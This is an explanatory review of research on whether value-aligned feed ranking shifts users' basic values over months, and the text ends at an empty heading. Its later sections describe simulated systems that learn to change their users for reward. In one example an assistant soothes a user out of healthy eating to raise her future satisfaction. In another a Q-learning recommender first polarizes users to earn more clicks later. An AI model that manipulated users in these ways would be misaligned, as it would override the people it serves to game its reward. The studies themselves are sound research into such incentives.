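# Measuring whether value-aligned recommendation changes users' values over months

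## Feeds, values and the question being asked

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees, and in what order. On social media, the result is the feed. Large platforms order the feed mainly by engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time each post is likely to get. In the past few years, researchers have built feeds that instead use value-aligned ranking, which orders posts by how well they express chosen values such as caring, tradition or tolerance.

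A feed that ranks posts expressing caring or tradition first every day for months might change how much its users care about those values. This is hard to establish because people's values also change for other reasons, and most social media trials have measured something else, usually political attitudes or mood.

### How a feed chooses its order

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate. A final step compares the top items with one another to avoid, for example, showing five posts about the same football match in a row.

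Engagement affects a feed's ranking through the score each post receives. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues explain in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that Twitter's published algorithm separately predicted how likely a user was to reply to a post, share it, visit the author's profile, or mark it "not interested". Such systems then combine the predictions into a single score, often by a weighted sum. PPC Land reported that the code X (formerly Twitter) released in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement, now with a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1. According to VentureBeat, X left out the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a reply counts compared with a like.

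No large platform ranks by engagement alone. Many also survey their users and demote clickbait. But platforms tend to favor engagement when it conflicts with these other signals. Bernstein and colleagues recount that Facebook tried demoting posts its users had called "bad for the world", but dropped the change because people then used Facebook less.

An engagement feed has a value profile too, even though nobody chose it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the posts in American users' X feeds for 19 basic values. Pleasure and novelty scored highest. On an index that gives more weight to posts near the top, values concerned with the self averaged 4.14 and values concerned with other people averaged 1.55. When participants set their own weights for the 19 values, the new order was almost unrelated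 to X's order (a mean rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). However, the reordered feeds drew on posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so engagement still influenced which posts could appear.

In that study, the user supplies the values. A feed is also called "value-aligned" when its designers choose a value they think is good for society. Bernstein and colleagues propose taking a concept that social scientists already know how to measure, such as support for partisan violence, turning its definition into instructions for a language model, and ranking posts by the model's ratings. In experiments they describe, feeds built this way reduced animosity between supporters of the two American parties, compared with feeds ranked by engagement.

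The software can be nearly the same whether users set the weights with sliders or the platform sets them, but a change in users means something different in each case. If Marta asks for more posts about caring and six months later cares less about achievement, that is a side effect she didn't request. If a platform demotes partisan hostility, making users calmer may be the whole purpose, and the dispute is then about who had the right to choose it.

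### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and basic values

Suppose Marta thinks her city's new mayor plans to cut night patrols. This is a belief, something she takes to be true. She also dislikes the mayor, which is an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular person, group or issue. When shown two posts, she opens the one about burglaries before the one about the concert hall. This ranking of particular options is a preference. She gives safety a lot of weight throughout her life, including in the flat she rented, the permanent job she took and the party she votes for. Safety is therefore one of her basic values, which are broad and lasting goals that guide a person's choices across situations.

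In May the mayor doubles the patrols. Marta abandons her belief, her attitude toward the mayor improves, and she starts reading the mayor's posts. She values security as much as before, which is why the patrols changed her attitude. A survey about the mayor would record a large change even though a survey of basic values would record none. Conversely, security could matter less to her by December while she still dislikes the mayor because of the concert hall.

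Attitudes and values are connected. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, report an experiment in which an attack on the value of equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on those attitudes did. A change in attitudes can therefore result from a change in values, but it can equally come from new information, as with Marta. Researchers who measure only attitudes cannot tell which of the two has happened.

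Researchers in this field distinguish preferences from values in different ways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses "preferences" for all the layers from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Much of computer science uses the word more narrowly, for a number representing how much a user would get out of a given item. A model in which "preferences shift" may therefore be describing a growing taste for cooking videos, and it would take a further argument to show a change in values such as caring or security.

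### Schwartz's circle

Most research on basic values uses a theory of ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range of values into 19 and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. They arrange the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and values far apart tend to conflict.

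| Group | Values | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power over people, power through resources, face (one's public image) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
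| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, equality and justice, protecting nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

A few values fall on the borders between groups. Hedonism belongs partly to self-enhancement, face leans toward security, and humility leans toward self-transcendence. The theory treats the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour wheel, so the borders are drawn for convenience. The data supported the 19 values and most of their predicted order, but they came from convenience samples, and about two thirds of the participants were students.

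The oppositions in the circle arise because acting on one value can get in the way of another. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives the example that someone pursuing personal success will often have less time to help others. Similarly, seeking novelty erodes old customs. A person can rate both values in such a pair as important, and the circle describes which one gives way when they conflict.

This matters for feeds because changing one value seems to change others. Hanel and colleagues cite experiments in which raising one value also raised its neighbours on the circle, lowered the opposite values and left those at right angles unchanged. A feed that made people more caring should therefore also make them somewhat less interested in power, and a study that measured only caring would miss the second change. The pattern also helps researchers check their results, since a rise in caring with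 no change elsewhere on the circle looks more like noise, or like participants giving the answer they think the researchers want. Caring may also have little room to rise, because people in most countries already rate benevolence, the family of values that includes it, as the most important.

### A reminder or a change

A film can make pleasure feel important for an evening to somebody who does not normally rate it highly. Psychologists call this value activation. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, explain that it is easy to mistake for a change in values, because a person who fills in a questionnaire straight after the cue will probably rate the activated value higher than they otherwise would. Activation also affects behaviour. In one experiment they describe, students whom researchers had reminded of self-transcendence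 values cooperated more in a game. The students could have done so without changing what they care about.

They argue that lasting change also requires the person to build a new way of organising experience and tie it to what they already think, which is more likely when the prompting is gradual and repeated. They add that the mechanism remains unclear. There is also little evidence on how long changes last. Their review covers 25 experiments that tried to change how important people consider a value, and only two included a delayed test, one after four weeks and the other after three months.

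A feed exposes users to content gradually and repeatedly, so it meets the condition for lasting value change better than a single laboratory session does. It also reminds users of particular values every day. If a user answers a values survey ten minutes after scrolling through posts about kindness, the score mixes any lasting change with the temporary effect of those reminders. Only a later measurement, away from the feed, could begin to separate them.

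Asking people about their values also reminds them of those values. Kanwal and Tran review decades of work in which the wording and order of questions changed the preferences people expressed, so they treat measurement as an intervention. Ranking a feed by a user's own values usually starts with asking for those values. So a fair comparison group would have to answer the same questions and set the same sliders, but get a different feed.

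### The question, stated exactly

Marta's values may change between January and June because she had a child or lost a job, so comparing the two months does not show what the feed did. Events can also change the values of whole populations. Hanel and colleagues cite research finding that the 2008 financial crisis raised conservation values among young Europeans.

The causal question compares two Junes. Write V(A) for the weight Marta would give to security after six months on feed A, and V(B) for the weight she would give it after the same six months on feed B. The effect of A relative to B is V(A) − V(B). If V(0) is her weight in January, the whole change under feed A splits into two parts:

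V(A) − V(0) = [V(B) − V(0)] + [V(A) − V(B)]

The first bracket is natural drift, the change that would have happened without the recommender under study. The second is the induced shift, the change the recommender caused. Marta lives through only one of the two Junes, so nobody can observe her induced shift directly.

Both brackets contain B, so neither can be calculated until B is specified. Suppose Marta's weight on security, on a six-point scale, ends at 4.3 under a value-aligned feed. It would have ended at 4.5 under an engagement feed, 4.3 under a chronological feed, and 4.1 with no social media. The value-aligned feed then lowered her concern for security by 0.2 compared with the engagement feed, left it unchanged compared with the chronological feed, and raised it by 0.2 compared with no social media.

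The three comparisons suit different decisions. A platform considering replacing its ranking would use the engagement feed as B. A chronological feed removes the personalised scoring and keeps the rest of the platform, although it favours whoever posts most often. Leaving the platform removes the ranking along with the friends, the posting and the hours spent. Studies of social media and well-being have mostly not separated algorithmic selection from everything else a platform does, as Stray and colleagues point out, so we can learn little about ranking from their results.

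*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses another B, a recommender that shows items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. This can work in a simulation, but few people would keep using a random feed for months.

Experimenters also have to choose who else switches to the new feed. Most trials change the feed for some users while everyone around them stays on the old one. If a whole platform changed, authors would start writing for the new ranking, so Marta would see different posts as well as a different order.

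Researchers can't observe the same person on both feeds over the same months, so they compare groups. Randomization means assigning people to feed A or feed B by chance, so that new parents, the recently unemployed and the politically obsessed appear in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The group on feed B is the control group, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average induced shift. This average can hide individual shifts. If a feed pushed half its users up and half down by the same amount, the average would be zero.

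Studies usually give such differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores in the sample are. If security scores have an SD of 0.8 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.08 points on Marta's scale. Studies report the estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. An interval from −0.05 to 0.15 SD is compatible with both no effect and a small rise, but people often misread it as proof that there was no effect.

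### When the feed moves the standard it is judged by

Measuring how well a value-aligned feed matches its user's values does not show whether the feed has changed those values. If the match between Marta's values and her feed improves over six months, the ranking may have become better at serving her, or her values may have drifted toward what it showed her. An agreement score taken at the end would be the same in both cases. Asking Marta whether she is satisfied does not help either, because the feed may have shaped the values by which she judges it.

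Engagement figures have the same limitation. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can reward a system for changing a user's values. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health is an easier way to do that than continuing to encourage better habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. She endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

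In a second example of the incentive, Bob does not want conspiracy videos and rates the first push toward them −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further push +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces the highest total over any run longer than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues note that the same scores can also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. A man who hates the first push toward exercise but is glad of every later one would have the same scores as Bob. The scores alone therefore don't show that the original Bob is the one to trust.

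A randomized trial removes part of this circularity. It can show that values changed in Marta's group and not in the control group, which a measure of agreement cannot. It does not settle whether to judge the feed by Marta's values in January or in June. Choosing her January values does not resolve this, because some of the change would have happened without the feed. If she had a child in March, a feed that still matches her January values may serve her badly in June, even if it never influenced her.

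## How a feed is ranked by its user's values

Suppose Marta wants more posts about caring and fewer about achievement. Ranking her feed this way requires a rating of how strongly each post expresses each value, and a weight for how much of that value she wants to see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a working system for X in which a language model rates the posts and the user provides the weights.

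### From a post to a score

A browser extension collects roughly 200 to 270 posts from the user's For You feed, which X's algorithm selects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then receives each post with its images and link descriptions, along with definitions of the 19 values and two examples the researchers labelled by hand. It scores the post on each value with a whole number from 0 to 6, where 1 means the post reflects the value a little and 6 means it reflects it strongly. For example, a post in which a manager explained how he rose to vice president at Amazon scored 6 for achievement, 5 for independent action and 0 for caring.

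A label of 0 can mean either that the post is unrelated to the value or that it contradicts it. For the value "tradition", a weather report and a call to abolish the monarchy both get 0.

Each value has a weight from −1 to 1. A positive weight moves posts that express the value up the feed, a negative weight moves them down, and a weight of 0 has no effect. In one experiment, the researchers used a 57-item questionnaire to measure how much priority each person gives each value, then ranked the feed by one of the person's top values at a time, with a weight of 1. In the other experiment, users set the weights themselves with 19 sliders, in steps of 0.25.

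Each post's score is the sum of its labels, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value (a "dot product"):

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v is a label and w is a weight. If Marta sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0, four imaginary posts would score as follows.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter thanks the nurses who looked after her father | 5 | 1 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
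| A photo of a sunset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rant calling charity volunteers fools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A founder describes how he built a home-care company | 2 | 6 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The software sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest and keeps X's order for ties. Marta would presumably hate the rant, but it ends up above the founder's story because the scale has no negative labels. Most posts get 0 on any given value, so ties are common. If a user turns down only one slider, a few posts sink and most of the feed stays in X's order.

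Adding up the labels also favours posts that express many values. When several values have their sliders set to 1, a post labelled 2 on four of them (8 points) ranks above a post labelled 6 on only one (6 points). In the feeds that participants built, all four groups of values became more prominent than in X's ranking. Self-transcendence gained most, rising 4.47 points on an index where the largest possible gain is about 42. A user on such a feed would see noticeably more posts about caring or equality, but these posts would not come close to filling the feed.

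### Whose reading of a post?

The labels are the least reliable part of the method. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from real X feeds for the same 19 values. One post was about how not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed equality and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

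Across all the posts, two people's ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.201, even though the raters had trained for the task and passed a short test. Rank correlation penalizes small disagreements heavily here, because most labels are 0 and a one-point difference can move a value many places. GPT-4o without special training agreed with people even less than they agreed with one another (0.165). A version trained on the posts that raters agreed about most reached 0.294, and adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised this to 0.334.

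Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built their feeds using GPT-4o without this extra training. Its labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater. Marta's feed is therefore sorted by roughly how an average American would read each post, which may differ from how she reads it. Raters disagreed most about caring, where a typical rater was 1.62 points from the average of the others.

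People also seem to read their own values into posts. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If months on a feed made Marta care more about achievement, she might notice more of it in the same posts. Her account of how her feed had changed would then be unreliable.

### What users could recognise

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 American X users pairs of feeds side by side. Each feed had 20 posts from the user's own For You feed. One kept X's order, and the other was sorted by one of the user's four highest-rated values. Participants picked the feed they thought contained more of that value and were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right in 89.7% of trials for caring and 62.0% for independent action, but did no better than chance for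 not upsetting others.

That July, another 250 people set their own sliders. Some could move only one, others up to two, three, four or five, and one group could move all 19. Each person then tried four times to pick out the feed that used their settings, with new posts each time. They succeeded in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for people who had moved one slider and 61.5% for people who had moved more than one. Moving more than two made little further difference.

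These results show that the labelling and sorting reflect a user's settings well enough for the user to notice. They don't show that people like the feed or would keep using it. In a trial lasting months, a recognition test would be a useful check that the two groups saw different feeds. It would also show whether participants can tell which feed they have, in which case they could guess what the researchers expect and answer the values questionnaire accordingly.

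Neither experiment can show whether anyone's values changed, because each lasted a single session and participants filled in the values questionnaire only once, before they saw a re-ranked feed. A second questionnaire at the end of the session would not have helped much, since any rise in scores could have been value activation.

Months of use would probably differ from a session in which a researcher asks people to set sliders. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a ten-day trial with 15 users of YouTube Shorts, who described the kinds of videos they wanted to see more or less of. Participants who had to remember to update these descriptions did so 0.14 times each on average, while those the software prompted as they scrolled did so 11.5 times. Content they wanted made up 49.3% of the feed in the prompted group and 20.3% in the unprompted group. The trial was tiny and dealt with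 preferences about videos, not basic values, but it suggests that Marta's slider settings in June would mostly be the ones she chose in January. If she did change them, the new settings might already reflect what the feed had shown her.

### A slider is not a value

Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, slider settings and questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.39, so the scores account for only about 15% of the variation in the settings. The correlation might have been lower if participants had not answered 57 questions about their values shortly before setting the sliders.

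Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also listened to 13 other people think aloud as they used the sliders. One turned achievement up to get more posts about AI. Another cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down, expecting other users to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Both were expressing a preference about posts, and that preference can change without any change in the basic value named on the slider.

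The choice of sliders also matters. For *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 145 values from six published lists. They dropped those that a single post could not express and merged those that overlapped, which left 78. The final list includes both broad goals, such as equality and wisdom, and features of posts, such as humour and spam. Their browser extension reorders a user's X feed live, using the same weighted sum with a coarser label scale of 0 to 2.

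In one experiment, 257 X users spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds with sliders for different values. 44 randomly chosen users had all 78 values, and the others had one of six shorter lists. People gave equality an average weight of 0.50 when it appeared in a short list but only 0.07 when all 78 values were available, possibly because they could then choose something closer to what they meant, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. Because assignment was random, the groups are unlikely to have differed this much in how they valued equality. If a platform added new sliders between two measurements, its users' weights could therefore shift a lot without any change in their values.

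Using the library also made some people think about values for the first time. In separate interviews with 12 users, many had no particular values in mind before they tried it. One saw "obedient", thought of videos about traditional wives and decided the value was not for her. This kind of reflection is another reason to have a control group set the same sliders.

### What X's own ranking amplifies

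On average, X's order was almost unrelated to the order of the feeds that people built with the sliders (mean Kendall's tau 0.06), but individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. These results don't show whether X ignores users' values when it ranks posts or tends to rank against them.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The researchers labelled the posts with the trained and personalised model from *Whose Values?* and estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared these estimates with how each user ranked the 19 values.

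The posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.150 with users' own (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132), so X tended to promote the posts that suited users less. On average, however, both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm amplified values slightly in line with their own.

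The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that X works against each user personally. The regression gives one amplification figure per value for the whole sample. Conservation values such as obeying rules and tradition gained most, and self-transcendence values such as caring lost most. Most people rate caring highly, so a ranking like this will conflict with many people's values even if it isn't based on each user's values. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, and in a replication it was −0.199 and 0.037. The amplification of conservation values may help explain this gap, since those values are more common on the right.

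These results are compatible with the earlier finding that pleasure and novelty are the most prominent values in X feeds. That finding concerns how much of each value a feed contains, while amplification concerns which posts the algorithm promotes from the accounts a user follows. A feed can be full of jokes because people post so many of them, even if the algorithm promotes posts about law and order more strongly.

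Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. Over the next 24 hours, participants tended to like and repost content that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.070 among Democrats and 0.056 among Republicans. The code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore lead the algorithm to show her more of them.

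This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so about 65 of these would be replies. The researchers also say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) went further, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

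X's algorithm may also have changed since 2024. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. He said the company had recently raised the weight on replies to friends' posts 15-fold, which had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

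### What a matched feed might do to its user

Many researchers who build these feeds worry that the feeds will reinforce users' existing values. Kolluri and colleagues warn of filter bubbles based on values, and Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be a "very scary and dark reality". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much a user can increase or decrease a value's influence on the feed.

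Cultivation theory, an older theory about television, gives one reason to expect reinforcement. It holds that years of viewing gradually shape how people see the world. In mainstreaming, one version of this effect, heavy viewers from different backgrounds drift toward a common outlook. In resonance, another version, content that matches viewers' own experience strengthens the outlook they already have. If a feed sorted by Marta's values has any effect of this kind, it should be resonance.

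Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cultivation*, looked for both effects on Bluesky, a social network where users choose among feeds that other people run. They compared users who began to engage with a News, Science or Blacksky feed with similar users who never did. The first group's writing moved toward the language of the feed they had joined. Blacksky, which centres on Black users and is the closest of the three to a feed that matches who its users are, changed emotional language and pronoun use the most.

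But people chose these feeds, and they may have joined because their interests were already changing. The study also measured language, which people often adapt to their audience. "Engaging" included posting to the feed, and someone who starts posting to a science feed will write more like a scientist whatever their values are.

Evidence from Twitter suggests that ranking a feed by its user's values may reinforce the user's political attitudes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 Twitter users which posts in their timelines were the kind they wanted to see more of. Ranking by those answers reduced angry and hostile content compared with Twitter's own ranking, but it may also have favoured political posts that users already agreed with. Since values and political leanings are correlated,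 ranking by values could also favour such posts. Marta might then become more hostile to the mayor's party without caring any more or less about security.

There are also good reasons to expect very little change. Users already follow accounts that share their values, so a matched feed gives them more of what they already see. The values they choose to increase in the feed are often ones they already rate near the top of the scale, leaving little room for an increase. They may also read less of such a feed. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that people were less likely to choose content that matched what they ideally wanted than content that matched what they actually wanted. They also enjoyed it less, although they felt their time was better spent.

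A hostile reaction seems the least likely result of seeing posts one agrees with, but it matters more for the engagement feed used as the comparison. If arguing with opponents makes people hold their values more firmly, an engagement feed full of provocations would strengthen those values too. Moving Marta to a matched feed would remove the arguments, which could leave her commitment to caring weaker than if she had stayed on the engagement feed. None of these studies measured whether arguing online has this effect on basic values.

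The most reasonable guess is that turning up a value in the feed slightly reinforces it in the user, mainly when the user does not yet rate it very highly. A trial could easily miss this effect, because if some users turn up caring and others turn up an opposing value such as achievement, the changes could cancel out in the group's average. When designers choose one value for everyone, as in the trials of prosocial re-ranking, comparing group averages can detect the shift. When users choose their own, researchers need to check whether each person's values moved in the direction of the weights they chose, and whether this happened more than in the control group.

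## Models of how recommendations can move preferences

Researchers have modelled two ways a recommender could change what people want. In the first, seeing more of something makes a user like it more, so they click on it more and the system shows it more often. This feedback loop needs no planning. In the second, the system learns from results over a long period. If some users are easier to please than others, such a system can get more clicks by first making a user easier to please.

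Nearly all of these models describe preferences, so applying them to a basic value such as caring, as the example below does, is an extrapolation.

### A toy model of drift

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Marta's concern for caring starts at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means none. Each month it rises by 0.05 times the weight her feed gives to posts about caring. Nothing else changes it, so natural drift is zero.

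If she sets the weight to 0.5 in January and keeps it there, her concern rises by 0.025 a month and reaches 0.80 after 12 months. If the platform instead asks her every month how much caring matters to her and resets the weight to her answer, her concern grows by 5% a month and reaches 0.5 × 1.05¹² ≈ 0.90. Re-asking makes the induced shift a third larger, even though the platform only followed her stated values each month.

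In both versions her concern would keep rising forever, which is unrealistic. Her upbringing, friends and habits might draw her back, so we can add a monthly pull of 0.1 times her distance from the starting point:

next month's value = value + 0.05 × weight − 0.1 × (value − 0.5)

Her concern stops changing when the push from the feed equals the pull. This happens when her concern reaches 0.75 if the weight is fixed at 0.5, or 1.0 with monthly re-asking.

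| Monthly pull | Fixed weight, after 12 months | Re-asked, after 12 months | Fixed weight, resting point | Re-asked, resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Re-asking users can therefore increase drift, even though it seems respectful. The increase can be large or almost zero, depending on the strengths of the push and the pull, which only experiments can measure. The effect also appears slowly. With a pull of 0.1, re-asking eventually adds 0.25 to Marta's concern for caring, but after six months it has added only about 0.015.

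The result also depends on how exposure changes preferences. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three findings from psychology into equations. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Their equation for it moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever she has just seen. Under this rule, a feed that exactly matched Marta's current values would leave them unchanged, however often the platform asked her about them again.

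But value sliders don't match a feed to how strongly a user holds a value. If caring is the only slider Marta has moved, a weight of 0.25 gives the same order as a weight of 1, with the posts most strongly about caring at the top. Even with a mild interest in caring, she could then see posts that are strongly about it, which would shift her preferences toward it.

Psychology experiments provide some effect sizes, but it would be a stretch to infer from them what months of posts about caring do to a basic value. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each further exposure to a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

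### Loops that nobody planned

Marta's two re-asked outcomes are special cases of an equation that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Interest normally grows without limit if k is above 0, and it settles if k is between −2 and 0. Marta's k is 0.05 without the pull and −0.05 with it.

Their simulation adds randomness. At each step, a user sees five of 100 items and is more likely to click on those that interest her. At the start, her chance of clicking on any given item is between 27% and 73%. Clicking on an item changes her interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changes her interest by the same amount in the other direction. Clicking raises interest for about half the items and lowers it for the rest, as boredom might. The simulation has no mechanism that returns her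 interests to their starting levels.

The researchers ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps. Four of them soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth, which chose items at random, also shifted her interests, but much more slowly. A system with perfect knowledge of her current interests changed them faster than two systems that had to learn them from clicks.

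Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedy was a constant supply of new items combined with some random exploration. This could work for videos but would be harder to apply to basic values, because a feed that ranks by Schwartz's 19 values can't keep adding new values.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a user's response to one video to predict whether she will like similar ones. Their system describes each user and each item with a list of numbers and uses how well the two lists match to predict whether the user will like the item. They assume that a user is slightly more likely to enjoy a well-matched item than the system predicts, and slightly less likely to enjoy a badly matched one. This gap between prediction and reality is largest when her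 opinion of an item is moderate, and it fades once her opinion is firm.

In one model, the user and the system provably never reach a stable balance. In simulations with 100,000 invented items, and with films and songs rated by real people, the predicted chance of liking an item moved toward 0 or 1. Recommendations increasingly concentrated on items similar to those the system initially predicted the user would like.

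However, the assumption comes close to guaranteeing this result. Each time the system updates its prediction to match the user's enthusiasm, her enthusiasm again rises slightly above the prediction. A different assumption can rule out runaway change. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user's opinion is a weighted average of her innate view and the recommendation, so it always stays between the two.

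Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial on Facebook's video recommendations, with about 37,000 people in each group. They chose people whose recommendations had contained more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, and cut the ranking scores of such videos by 90% for one group. That group saw progressively fewer of them than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. One would expect this widening gap from a feedback loop running in reverse. But the system's estimates of these users could have changed while their tastes stayed the same, and the trial didn't measure those separately.

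### Systems that gain by changing their users

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions. It can produce systems that look ahead, which none of these loops requires. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied whether such a system would learn to change its users' opinions because this brings more clicks later.

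In the simulation, a system recommends 30 political posts in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing post. The simulation includes one form of influence, in which posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

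Suppose eight right-wing posts were enough to bring this user to the limit (the eight is an invented figure). Showing those eight posts and then 22 left-wing posts would yield 17.3 expected clicks, 0.8 from the first group and 16.5 from the second. Showing only left-wing posts would yield 12. With ten posts in total, starting with the eight right-wing posts would yield 2.3 expected clicks, compared with 4 from showing only left-wing posts. The system therefore has an incentive to polarize the user only when it counts rewards far enough ahead.

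The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the system learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their tastes, showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom its recommendations could not polarize, it mostly followed initial preferences.

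A much simpler system earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that a platform might lose little reward by avoiding the polarizing strategy, at least in this simulation.

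Training a system only on immediate results does not always stop it from learning to act for later reward, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one of their tests, cooperating lowers a learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. But many cooperated in large populations under population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner was still learning from immediate rewards, but selection favoured those that benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

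Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article always increases users' interest in its topic, and where users who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender only had to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among systems more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones trained normally. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the simulation so that interests would shift. They found that a different training method can enlarge those shifts without any change in the stated goal.

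A company that tests several ranking systems for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement does something similar by hand. If one system gets more clicks partly because it has changed its users' preferences, the company may select it without knowing why it got more clicks.

How a value-aligned feed could change a user's values depends largely on whether the system learns from results. The browser extension that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built for X just sorts posts by labels and weights, so it could affect Marta only through the unplanned loop. A system trained to maximize the match between her feed and her current values could also raise its score by moving her toward values that many posts express, because those are easier to match.

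These simulations show that an incentive exists under their assumptions and that particular algorithms can find it, but not that deployed feeds act on it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests on YouTube in which reinforcement learning changed watch time by less than 1%. That figure doesn't show whether any of the change came from altering what viewers like.

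### The hand-built user

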